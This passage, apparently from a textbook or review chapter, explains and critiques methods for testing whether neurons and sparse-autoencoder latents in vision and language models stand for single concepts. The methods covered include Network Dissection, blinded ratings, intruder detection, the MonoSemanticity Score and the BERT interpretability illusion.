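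Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested this claim with a numerical score. They assembled images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of nearly 1,200 concepts appears: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset. They scaled the unit's activation map up to the size of the image and marked the region above the threshold, $M$. Then they compared $M$ with the region $L$ that people had labelled with the concept, using intersection over union (IoU):

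$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

Both areas are totals over the dataset. Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 5,000 positions, lamps cover 4,000, and the two share 1,000. The union is 8,000, so the IoU is 0.125.

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its IoU was above 0.04. The invented lamp unit passes easily, although only 20% of its marked area is on lamps and it covers only 25% of the lamp area. Even a unit with 8% on both measures would pass, so "detector" means much less here than it did for the poodle latent. The score is more useful for comparing networks, since changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the networks' ranking.

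The rotation test was such a comparison. The researchers took the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, in a version trained to recognise places. When they replaced the axes with a randomly rotated set, the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. The rotated layer contains the same information, because undoing the rotation before the next layer gives the same outputs. If concepts appeared in most directions, the number should have stayed about the same. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both of the networks it rotated.

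The two tests used different networks and layers, but I suspect they disagree mainly because they measured different things. Szegedy's team asked whether the few strongest images for a direction look alike, and a person who sees the images before naming the concept can usually find something they share. Random directions in the language model BERT can look meaningful in the same way. Network Dissection fixes the list of concepts in advance and compares each one with every region above the threshold.

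A random direction could do well on the first test and badly on the second. In 256 dimensions, it gives each neuron a weight of roughly 1/16, positive or negative. Its highest values may come from images on which a few neurons are extremely active, and those images could look as coherent as the top images for individual neurons. Lower values mix contributions from many neurons.

The rotation test is good evidence that those neurons were better than random directions, but not that they were better than well-chosen ones. Bau and colleagues note that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units. The test also can't match any axis, rotated or not, to a concept missing from the labelled set.

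### The 2023 ratings of latents and neurons

Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with learned directions instead of random ones. One of the authors rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. To avoid judging an axis only by its strongest examples, the team divided each activation range into 11 evenly spaced intervals, sampled from them uniformly, and had the rater score each sampled interval separately. The rater formed a hypothesis about the axis and then gave points for:

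- confidence in the hypothesis (0–3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0–5)
- how well the output tokens that the axis promotes fit it (0–3), with a possible extra point if the ones that don't fit have clearly weaker effects
- how specific the hypothesis is (0–3)

The maximum total is 14, because only an axis that has lost marks on its output tokens can get the extra point. The median score for latent intervals was 12. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

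That gap is large, but the sample was small. One person with a stake in the project scored all 412 intervals, which came from 162 latents and neurons, or about two and a half intervals per axis. The team had also excluded 460 of the 4,096 latents, which were never or almost never active. Latents also scored higher than neurons in a test with a language model, but by a smaller margin. Given a written explanation of an axis, the model was 74% accurate at picking out the tokens that the axis promotes for latents and 58% accurate for neurons, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

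The larger problem is that the result may not generalise to large models. The model had one layer and 512 ReLU neurons, so each neuron may have had to represent far more concepts than a neuron in a large model does. The ratings show that SAEs can find axes that are much cleaner than the neurons of a tiny model.

### Newer comparisons

Fereidouni and colleagues ran a comparison on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. They used texts with known labels, such as news stories sorted by topic. For each axis, they estimated the distribution of its values on each of the $k$ concepts, $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Their separability score is a normalised Jensen–Shannon distance, where $M$ is the average of the distributions and $H$ is entropy in bits:

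$$S = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac1k \sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the axis has the same distribution on every concept, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. Suppose an axis takes only two values, and is high on 90% of sports stories and 10% of business stories. Then $H(M) = 1$, the entropy of the axis within each topic is 0.47, and $S = \sqrt{0.53} \approx 0.73$.

These are the average scores for Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents:

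| Texts and number of concepts | Model's own coordinates | 16k latents | 65k latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4) | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics (4) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions (6) | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Named entities (7) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Encyclopaedia topics (14) | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The latents do better than the neurons in every comparison, including in the DeepSeek model. But the "neurons" in this study are coordinates of the residual stream, and the architecture gives no reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. We therefore can't tell from this result whether latents are better than MLP neurons.

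The score can also rank a less selective axis above a more selective one. An axis whose values are around 10 on sports, 20 on business, 30 on science and 40 on world news responds to all four topics, but it scores a perfect 1 because the distributions don't overlap. An axis that is high on sports and has the same faint noise on the other three topics is an ideal sports detector, but it scores only 0.64. If the noise were exactly zero, its score would rise to 1, because the paper has a special rule for axes that are active on just one topic. This rule may account for some of the latents' advantage, since latents are often exactly zero and residual-stream coordinates almost never are.

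The score does seem to track how selectively some methods can remove a concept. Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove one concept from a model's predictions while leaving the others alone. Their method uses an activation's value to estimate the probability that it came from the target concept, and shrinks the activation accordingly. It was more selective on latents than on the model's coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they set the relevant axes to zero instead, latents were more selective in only 19 of 40. Across models and datasets, separability had a correlation of 0.77 with the selectivity of their method and similar ones that only partly suppress activations.

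Arora and colleagues did test MLP neurons. They asked how few axes are enough to reproduce a behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, namely choosing a verb that agrees with its subject ("The parents … are"). Let $m$ be the gap between the scores the model gives to the right and wrong verb forms. They kept the most important axes, $C$, at their real values and set all the others to their averages. Then they measured how much of the gap survived:

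$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the gap when every axis is set to its average. About 200 neurons brought faithfulness close to 1, so MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE latents.

Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs because they used a noisier method of ranking the axes by importance, and because they used the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions have been added together, instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from activations. We would expect this if the elementwise nonlinearity is what makes neuron axes special, since output coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own. The pattern was much the same in two Gemma-2 models.

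A sparse set of neurons isn't necessarily monosemantic, though, since 200 neurons can handle verb agreement even if each also has several unrelated functions on other texts. The result does undermine the habit of dismissing neurons without testing them. An SAE should have to beat both the MLP neurons of the same model and a set of latents with frozen random directions.

Some individual neurons had effects that were easy to understand. Arora and colleagues rescaled the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. They list this neuron with a minus sign because the negative half of its range produces this effect.

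### The sign of the axis

A neuron with a negative activation adds its output vector to the residual stream in reverse, so the negative half of its range can have a separate function. In Llama-3.1-8B, neuron 12056 in layer 19 is negative on English plural subjects, such as "they", and positive, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms meaning "can". Arora and colleagues therefore describe each half separately. A fitted direction also has two ends to inspect, but a ReLU latent has only one, so an SAE needs two latents to cover an axis with a different concept at each end.

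Many current language models use gated neurons, for which even the sign of the activation isn't enough. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, explain that such a neuron takes two dot products with its input $x$, a "gate" value and an "in" value. In the common SwiGLU version, its activation is

$$a = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

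Swish is close to a ReLU, but it dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so an activation can be positive when the gate and in values are both positive or both negative. A gate value of 2 and an in value of 3 give an activation of about 5.3, while −1 and −3 give only about 0.8. Because Swish never goes below about −0.28, activations with a negative gate are usually small, and a list of the strongest examples will tend to leave them out.

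Gerstner and Schütze built a tool that shows examples for each of the four sign combinations separately. They demonstrate it on a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector promotes the token "again":

| Gate | In | Activation | What the strongest examples have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | Positive | No obvious pattern |
| + | − | Negative | The next token is usually an adverb like "meanwhile" or "instead" |
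| − | + | Negative, usually small | No obvious pattern |
| − | − | Positive, usually small | "Again" is often the next token, or a plausible one |

The gate is positive and the in value negative in 67.7% of the neuron's activations. Both values are negative in 17.3%, and these are the activations that make the neuron interpretable. Someone who looked only at the largest positive and negative activations would have missed this combination.

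This one neuron was picked to show what the tool can do, so we can't infer from it how common such cases are. But for a gated neuron, the tester should decide in advance whether the claim is about the whole neuron, one half of its range or one sign combination. With four sign combinations, every neuron has four chances to appear monosemantic, so anyone who reports the best one should also say how often it occurs and describe the other three.

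## Reading heatmaps of the top-activating examples

Most testers start by looking at the inputs on which an axis takes its highest values. For a language model, they usually display these inputs as a heatmap, in which darker colours mark tokens with higher activations. Heatmaps are a quick way to form a hypothesis about what an axis stands for. Researchers have also developed several measurements based on the same idea, which give a number in place of a reader's impression.

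### From a corpus to coloured snippets

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of texts (the corpus).
2. Record the axis's activation at every token.
3. Keep the highest activations, often around 20.
4. Cut out a window of text around each of these peaks.
5. Colour each token in the window by its activation.
6. Read the snippets and look for what the coloured tokens have in common.

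Several choices, including the choice of corpus, can change what the reader sees. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes three neurons that respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English. In an all-English corpus, the German neuron would still have 20 top-activating examples, but none would contain its concept. The size of the corpus also matters. A latent that is active on 0.01% of tokens would be active on about 100 tokens in a corpus of a million, so its top 20 would be a fifth of the tokens it responds to there.

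Duplicates can make an axis look narrower than it is. Web text is full of repeated licences, cookie notices and song lyrics. A sentence that appears in 20 documents can fill the whole list of 20 examples, and every word in that sentence will then look like part of the pattern. One long article about poodles can have a similar effect by supplying all 20 peaks. Removing near-copies and keeping only one peak per document helps prevent this.

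Window lengths vary a lot. Elhage and colleagues used snippets a few paragraphs long, while Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used 32 tokens. Most language models process text from left to right, so only the token itself and the text before it can affect its activation. A short window may cut off the text that caused the activation. For example, one neuron in *Softmax Linear Units* appears to respond to numbers only when they count people. With too little context, it would seem to respond to numbers in general.

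The text after the peak can't have caused the activation, but it can show what the model was about to predict. For example, one neuron is active on the token "st" and makes the model more likely to predict "rag" next, as in "st|rag|glers". If the window ended at the peak, the reader would see "st" but not the "rag" that follows.

The last setting is the colour scale. The darkest colour can stand for the highest activation in each snippet, or for the highest activation that the axis reaches anywhere. Suppose the invented poodle latent has these peaks on three captions:

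| Token at the peak | Activation | Shade, scale set per example | Shade, scale set per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "poodle" | 6.0 | 100% | 100% |
| "beagle" | 1.5 | 100% | 25% |
| "containers" | 0.6 | 100% | 10% |

If each example has its own color scale, the port caption looks as strong as the poodle caption. If all examples for the axis share one scale, the port caption looks weaker, but its shading may be so faint that the reader misses it. Printing the peak activation next to each snippet avoids both problems. The choice of scale matters less for the very top examples, whose peaks are often similar, than for examples from lower in the activation range.

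Uncoloured tokens can also help a reader work out what a neuron detects. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that is active on the last token of "Trend|ing". A reader might guess that it detects words ending in "ing", but an uncoloured "ing" at the end of another word would contradict that guess. A heatmap shows such a counterexample only if one happens to fall inside the snippets.

### What a Neuronpedia page adds

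Neuronpedia is a public website with heatmaps for the latents and neurons of many open models. A typical page for a latent lists text snippets in order of activation, strongest first, with the tokens shaded by activation. It also shows a histogram of the latent's activations, the share of tokens on which it is active, and a short label, usually written by a language model. The page also lists the output tokens that the latent promotes and suppresses most. Visitors can enter their own text to see how active the latent is on it.

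It is best to read the label last. Someone who has just read "poodles" will probably find poodles in the snippets and miss the port. The text box is useful because it lets the reader try cases that could prove the hypothesis wrong.

The tokens a neuron makes more or less likely are a partly independent check on what its top-activating examples suggest. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron whose snippets all seemed to contain base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed-case letters and digits. The neuron raised the probability of tokens from random mixed-case strings and lowered that of common English words. Apart from a complication with normalisation, a neuron in a one-layer model has no other effect, so the snippets and output tokens together describe a complete rule, which is to predict more base64 when the text so far is base64. In a deeper model, later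 layers can also use the neuron's output, and the token lists don't include those effects.

### From image patches to the sentiment neuron

Researchers were describing neurons by their strongest inputs well before there were large language models. Feucht and Bau begin their account with Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed computing the input that activates a neuron most:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(x)$$

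Here $h(x)$ is the neuron's activation, and the input has a fixed size $\rho$ because enlarging the input could otherwise often raise the activation without limit. In a network trained on handwritten digits, this method produced lines and curves for neurons in early layers and whole digits for those in late layers.

An optimised image can be very unlike the images that normally activate the neuron. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, repeat an example from Ferenc Huszár about a neuron that responds to random static. The optimal image might be a plain grey square, because grey is the most probable value for every pixel, though no real static looks like that. Using the top-activating images from a dataset, or just the patches that activate the neuron, avoids this problem.

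Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, did something similar for text. They trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or the Linux source code. These networks have memory cells, and each cell carries a number $c$ from one character to the next. The researchers coloured each character by $\tanh(c)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1. Every cell has the same colour scale because tanh stays within that range. But tanh also hides differences between large values, since a $c$ of 3 and a $c$ of 10 both give results above 0.99.

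Some cells turned on inside quotations, comments or the brackets after "if". Another cell's activation increased as code became more deeply indented. One cell tracked position in the line, with an activation that started high and fell with each character until the next line break. A heatmap of whole lines shows this as a gradual change in colour. A list of the highest activations would contain only the beginnings of lines, so the cell would look like a detector of line breaks.

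The quotation cell found by Karpathy and colleagues tracked a quotation about 230 characters long, though training passed error signals back through only 100 characters. A modern 32-token window holds roughly 130 characters of English, so it could fall entirely inside such a quotation. The snippet would then be one solid colour and contain no quotation marks. Karpathy and colleagues wanted to show that interpretable cells exist in networks trained on real text. A few good examples are enough to show that, but not to estimate how common such cells are.

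*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) reported a single unit that performs sentiment analysis in a network trained only to predict the next byte of text. Examples from one end of an axis may not be enough to identify its concept. The top-activating examples for this "sentiment neuron", for instance, would contain only praise or only complaints. The paper also found that the unit directly influences the text the model generates, which a heatmap could not have established.

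Leavitt and Morcos argue that work on individual neurons relied too heavily on pictures. An evocative picture can make people feel that they understand a neuron, whether or not it is accurate. Researchers may pick the examples that suit them, even unintentionally, and may see their own expectations in the pictures, as in a Rorschach test. Leavitt and Morcos don't reject intuition, but they want researchers to turn their intuitions into specific, falsifiable hypotheses and to use numbers where possible.

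### Blinded ratings

*Softmax Linear Units* used heatmaps to compare two kinds of language model. The ordinary kind applies a common nonlinear function, GeLU, to each neuron separately. The new kind used a function called SoLU, which makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax gives each neuron a share of a fixed total, with most going to the largest inputs. Multiplying each input by its share turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The researchers hoped that penalising activity spread over many neurons would lead to concepts having their own neurons.

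To test this, some of the paper's authors rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, a rater looked at about 20 snippets containing tokens that strongly activated it, with the activations shown in shades of red. The rater had one to two minutes to find a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music. If the rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations, the rater marked the neuron as interpretable. The raters rated 60 neurons from each of ten models (five sizes of each kind).

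In models with 1 to 40 layers, the raters found about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. With 240 neurons of each kind, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the 64-layer models, they found 33% and 42% interpretable, or about 20 and 25 neurons out of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap may be smaller because neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

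SoLU models also have an extra normalisation step, so the team rated 60 more neurons from a 16-layer model that had this step but not SoLU. This model's result was about halfway between the other two, so the normalisation may account for some of the improvement.

Two raters found about 40% of the ordinary neurons interpretable, while the third found only about 20%. All three found about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. After the blinding ended, the team thought the third rater had a higher bar and was less willing to ignore small activations. So the ratings are more reliable for comparing the two kinds of model than for estimating the share of interpretable neurons in either.

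The 80% rule also lets some polysemantic neurons through. If each of 20 snippets has one strong peak, 16 have to fit. A neuron with 16 snippets about music passes whether the other four are all about tax law or are unrelated to each other. Four exceptions on one topic are much stronger evidence of a second concept, so a rater should record what the exceptions are as well as how many there are.

Raters also saw almost no cases in which the concept was present but the neuron was inactive. They could therefore label a neuron as a music neuron even if it responded to only some phrases about music. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the ratings, because a neuron that looks monosemantic on its top-activating examples may not be monosemantic in general.

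### Finding the example that doesn't belong

A rater who reports a pattern may be wrong, but intruder detection is a simple way to check whether the pattern is clear enough to use. In 2009, Jonathan Chang and colleagues used it to test the topics found by a statistical model of text. They added an out-of-place word to a topic's word list and asked people to spot it. Paulo and Belrose adapted this method to SAE latents.

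Each question in an intruder test has five text snippets. Four activate the latent, all within the same tenth (decile) of its activation range. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Markers surround the active tokens in the four real examples and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder, so that it doesn't stand out. The judge, a person or a language model, picks the intruder. The latent's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the deciles, and random guessing would score 20%.

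The method needs no written label. Paulo and Belrose consider this an advantage because a bad label can make a good latent look bad, and because people may recognise a concept they can't easily put into words.

The tested latents came from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. The two authors were the human judges. Their accuracy averaged 65% over 56 latents, rising to 78% in the highest deciles. It was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

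Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores. The two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other on a smaller test, so the model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed among themselves. The model's scores tended to be lower, though, so they aren't interchangeable with human scores. The choice of model also matters, since the smallest one, Llama 3.1 8B, was only 27% accurate and had a correlation of 0.64 with the human judges.

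Paulo and Belrose also tried a much cheaper method that doesn't need a large language model. A small network with 22 million parameters turns each snippet into a vector (an embedding). The score depends on whether a new activating snippet $q$ is closer to a set of activating snippets $E^+$ than to a set of non-activating ones $E^-$:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}_{e \in E^+} \cos(q, e) - \text{mean}_{e \in E^-} \cos(q, e)$$

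For a non-activating snippet, the comparison is reversed. These scores correlated with the human intruder scores at only 0.48. For samples of 56 latents, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.74–0.90 for Claude and 0.25–0.66 for the embeddings, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. The embeddings probably do worse because each one represents the whole snippet, while the latent may respond to one token in it. There is also no reason to expect the small network to have learned what the markers mean.

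A high intruder score doesn't rule out two concepts. Take a latent that is active equally often on Socrates and on Los Angeles, with an intruder about baking. If all four real examples are about the same topic, or if they split two and two, baking is the only topic that appears once, and a careful judge will pick it. One of these happens half the time. Otherwise the examples split three and one, leaving two odd ones out, and the judge has to guess. The expected accuracy is

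$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 75\%$$

This clearly polysemantic latent would score higher than the average latent in the study. It could even score 100% if all its strong activations were on Socrates and all its weak ones on Los Angeles, because the four real examples always come from the same decile.

A second version of the task can detect that case. All five snippets activate the latent, but one comes from a different decile. If the latent stood for one concept that is either present or absent, strong and weak examples would look alike, and accuracy would stay near 20%. Llama 3.1 70B was 51% accurate when four snippets came from the top decile and one from the bottom. With four weak snippets and one strong one, its accuracy was about 13%, perhaps because the weak snippets are so varied that one of them usually stands out more than the strong one.

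Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these latents aren't both monosemantic and binary. Some might represent one concept that comes in degrees. In that case, a strong intruder among weak examples should be about as easy to find as a weak intruder among strong ones.

### The MonoSemanticity Score

For images, Pach and colleagues replaced the judge with a formula. Their MonoSemanticity Score (MS) is a version of the weighted coherence average. It needs an outside image encoder $E$, a separate network that turns each image into a vector. The similarity of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the activations $a_n$ are rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

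$$s_{nm} = \frac{E(x_n) \cdot E(x_m)}{\|E(x_n)\|\,\|E(x_m)\|}, \qquad \tilde a_n = \frac{a_n - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

Suppose a latent has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 on two parrots, 0.2 on a ruler, and 0 on everything else. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the ruler. The three pairs get weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16, so the score is

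$$\frac{0.8 \cdot 0.9 + 0.2 \cdot 0.1 + 0.16 \cdot 0.1}{0.8 + 0.2 + 0.16} \approx 0.65$$

An unweighted average would be 0.37. If the ruler's activation fell to 0.05, the score would rise to 0.82. The formula covers the whole activation range, unlike a list of top examples, but weak activations have little influence on the score.

Pach and colleagues tested whether people agree with the score by showing them the 16 top-activating images for each of two axes and asking which set looked more focused on one thing. The study had 1,000 questions and 71 participants. Each question got three answers, and the majority answer matched the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the two axes' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The researchers deliberately included pairs with gaps of every size, so agreement on randomly chosen pairs could be different.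 Participants saw only top examples, so the study doesn't show that the score detects a second concept at lower activations.

The researchers used MS to compare SAE latents with the original axes of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In the last layer, the best original axis scored 0.01, while the best latent scored 0.82 in an SAE with no more latents than the layer has dimensions. About 90% of that SAE's latents scored higher than the original axes.

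This comparison is less informative than it looks because CLIP's original axes all had almost the same score, with an average of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of 0.0002 in the last layer. The rescaling is probably the reason. A latent is exactly 0 on most images, so those images drop out of the average, but an original axis takes positive and negative values, and rescaling turns only the lowest one into 0. If a typical image ends up near 0.5, nearly every pair of images counts, and the score is close to the average similarity of all the images in the dataset.

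With 50,000 images, there are about 1.25 billion pairs, and only 120 of them are among the top 16 images. Even if those 16 images were all parrots, the score would hardly change. So MS may mostly reflect that latents are sparse. A fairer test would keep the same top share of activations for both kinds of axis and set the rest to zero. The original axes are also coordinates of the residual stream or of the network's final output, which are weaker baselines than MLP neurons.

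### When the encoder inflates the score

The scores also depend heavily on the outside encoder. The 0.0135 figure comes from DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. When Pach and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model as the encoder, the same axes averaged about 0.48.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* traces this kind of inflation to anisotropy, the tendency of an encoder's vectors to point in similar directions, which gives even unrelated images a high cosine similarity. The average similarity between images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another model of images and text) and 0.07 for DINOv3. MS was also highest with CLIP, then BLIP2, then DINOv3, whichever network the SAE came from.

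Much of the inflation seems to be a shift in the baseline, which is easy to correct for. If $\bar s$ is the average similarity of all pairs of images, one can report how far the score gets from $\bar s$ towards its maximum of 1:

$$\frac{\text{MS} - \bar s}{1 - \bar s}$$

The latents of one SAE in Pach and colleagues' study had an average MS of 0.23 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.62 with CLIP. Correcting for each encoder's baseline, with the original axes' scores as estimates of $\bar s$, changes these averages to 0.22 and 0.27. An MS of 0.6 therefore means little unless the tester also reports the encoder and its baseline.

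The 2026 paper proposes dropping the outside encoder altogether. Its Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) compares the sets of latents that two images activate, $B_n$ and $B_m$, counting a latent as active if it exceeds its average activation on the training data:

$$T(B_n, B_m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cap B_m| + \alpha\,|B_n \setminus B_m| + \beta\,|B_m \setminus B_n|}$$

The paper sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, so two inputs that share four of their five latents have a similarity of 0.67, instead of the 0.8 they would get if both parameters were 0.5. A latent's TMS is the average of $T$ over up to 1,000 random pairs of the images that activate it. All images over the threshold get the same weight, however strongly they activate the latent.

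One latent of an SAE on DINOv3 had top images that mixed animals, textures, boats and food. Its TMS was 0.05, lower than the 0.12 of a latent for islands and musical instruments, but its MS was higher.

A larger test measured whether SAEs with higher average scores made it easier to remove a concept. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the latents, set the most important latents for one class of image to zero, and recorded how far accuracy on that class fell. They did this for 18 SAEs on each network. With four latents removed, the correlations between average score and loss of accuracy were:

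| Network | Average similarity between images | Correlation with TMS | Correlation with MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

TMS did better on CLIP, where the inflation is worst, but not on the other two networks. With 18 SAEs per network, even the CLIP difference could be partly luck. The comparisons are also between whole SAEs, so they don't show how well either score picks out individual monosemantic latents. Testers with access to an encoder like DINOv3 seem to have little reason to give up MS.

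TMS has its own weakness because it relies on the SAE under test to measure how similar images are. If the SAE gives unrelated images the same latents, those images will count as coherent. Both scores can also be too low for a concept that appears in many different settings. A latent for the colour red would be active on strawberries, fire engines and lipstick, and it might score poorly even if it responded only to red.

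## How top-activating examples mislead

The examples that activate an axis most strongly can share an obvious pattern that reveals little about the axis. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a language model from 2018. Many neurons seemed to have clear meanings in one corpus, but many of those meanings disappeared when the researchers tried to confirm them in another.

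### One neuron with three meanings

BERT reads a special marker at the start of every sentence. The researchers used the final layer's vector for this marker as a summary of the sentence. This vector has 768 coordinates, which they call neurons. They computed the vectors for 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Then they looked at the sentences in each corpus that had the highest values on a given neuron.

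For neuron 221, these sentences had little in common across corpora:

- On Quora, they were questions about what a song means.
- In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or a band's record deal in 2010.
- In the novels, a character took something out, such as a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

Someone with only one of these corpora would have had a plausible label and no reason to doubt it.

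To see how common this was, six annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two annotators judged each set, and a pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

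| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The paper gives no confidence intervals, but standard 95% intervals for the three main percentages would be about 61–91%, 66–91% and 5–31%. So top-activating sentences do have more in common than random ones. But they have about as much in common when the direction is random, so a coherent top ten isn't evidence that an axis is special.

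The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. It isn't clear how many neurons were averaged. The paper's counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, as they would if each neuron had been paired with only one corpus.

These "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's output, so the result doesn't show that MLP neurons are no better than random directions. In the AlexNet rotation test, individual units did much better than random directions.

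### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes: unusual corpora, clusters of similar sentences, and annotators who see patterns that aren't there.

A geographical comparison may help with the first two. The ten northernmost towns in Italy are German-speaking, and the ten northernmost in France have Flemish names. Each list has a clear pattern because neighbouring towns resemble each other, even though "north" means neither German nor Flemish. The patterns differ because the countries are in different places.

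BERT's sentence vectors have a similar layout, with each corpus in its own region. A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between corpora. In the other 62%, every top example from one corpus had a higher value than every top example from the other, so a combined list would have contained only one of the two patterns. A pattern that changes with the corpus therefore doesn't prove that an axis is polysemantic. One of the corpora may lack the concept, as an English corpus would for a neuron that responds to German.

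To test whether clusters of similar sentences produce the patterns, the researchers compared how similar a direction's top ten sentences are to one another with how similar each is to its nearest neighbours in the corpus. If the top ten all came from one cluster, the two distributions of similarities should match. The overlap score, which can go up to 1, averaged 0.026 for directions that looked meaningful and 0.010 for those that didn't (p = 0.0004). The difference supports the explanation, but both averages are low, so the test doesn't establish that clusters account for most of the patterns.

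Unusual sentences also fill many of the lists, because a vector far from the others can have a high value on many directions at once. One Quora question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The most distant 1% of Quora sentences took up 48% of all top-ten places. Two of the three most frequent sentences were questions about songs, full of quotation marks, much like the Quora examples for neuron 221. That neuron's first "meaning" may therefore reflect Quora's outliers more than the neuron. Outliers don't fully explain the illusion, though, since it persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

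The annotators differed too. One found 40 patterns in 25 directions, while two others found fewer than 0.6 patterns per direction.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The paper distinguishes three ways in which a model could lay out a concept:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along the direction leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
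- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region occupied by one corpus.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction along which it steadily becomes more common.

All three can produce a coherent set of ten top-activating examples, but only a global concept supports a claim about the axis that holds for new kinds of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for global concepts using single tokens as stand-ins. They divided each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a token became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. A random ordering of five numbers would pass 2 times in 120 (1.7%). In single corpora, 23–30% of neuron-token pairs passed, but only 1.6% changed in the same direction in all four corpora.

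That share is small, but it is about 25 times what we would expect if the corpora were independent. The expected share is 0.06%, which is the product of the four single-corpus rates for rising tokens plus the corresponding product for falling tokens. So some global directions probably exist. The tokens that most often changed steadily were the quotation mark and common words like "can" and "is". A person reading ten sentences would be unlikely to notice a change in how often such words appear.

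A list of the ten top-activating sentences can also hide global concepts. If a direction blends ten such concepts, each sentence might represent a different one, and the list would look meaningless.

### A test with known concepts

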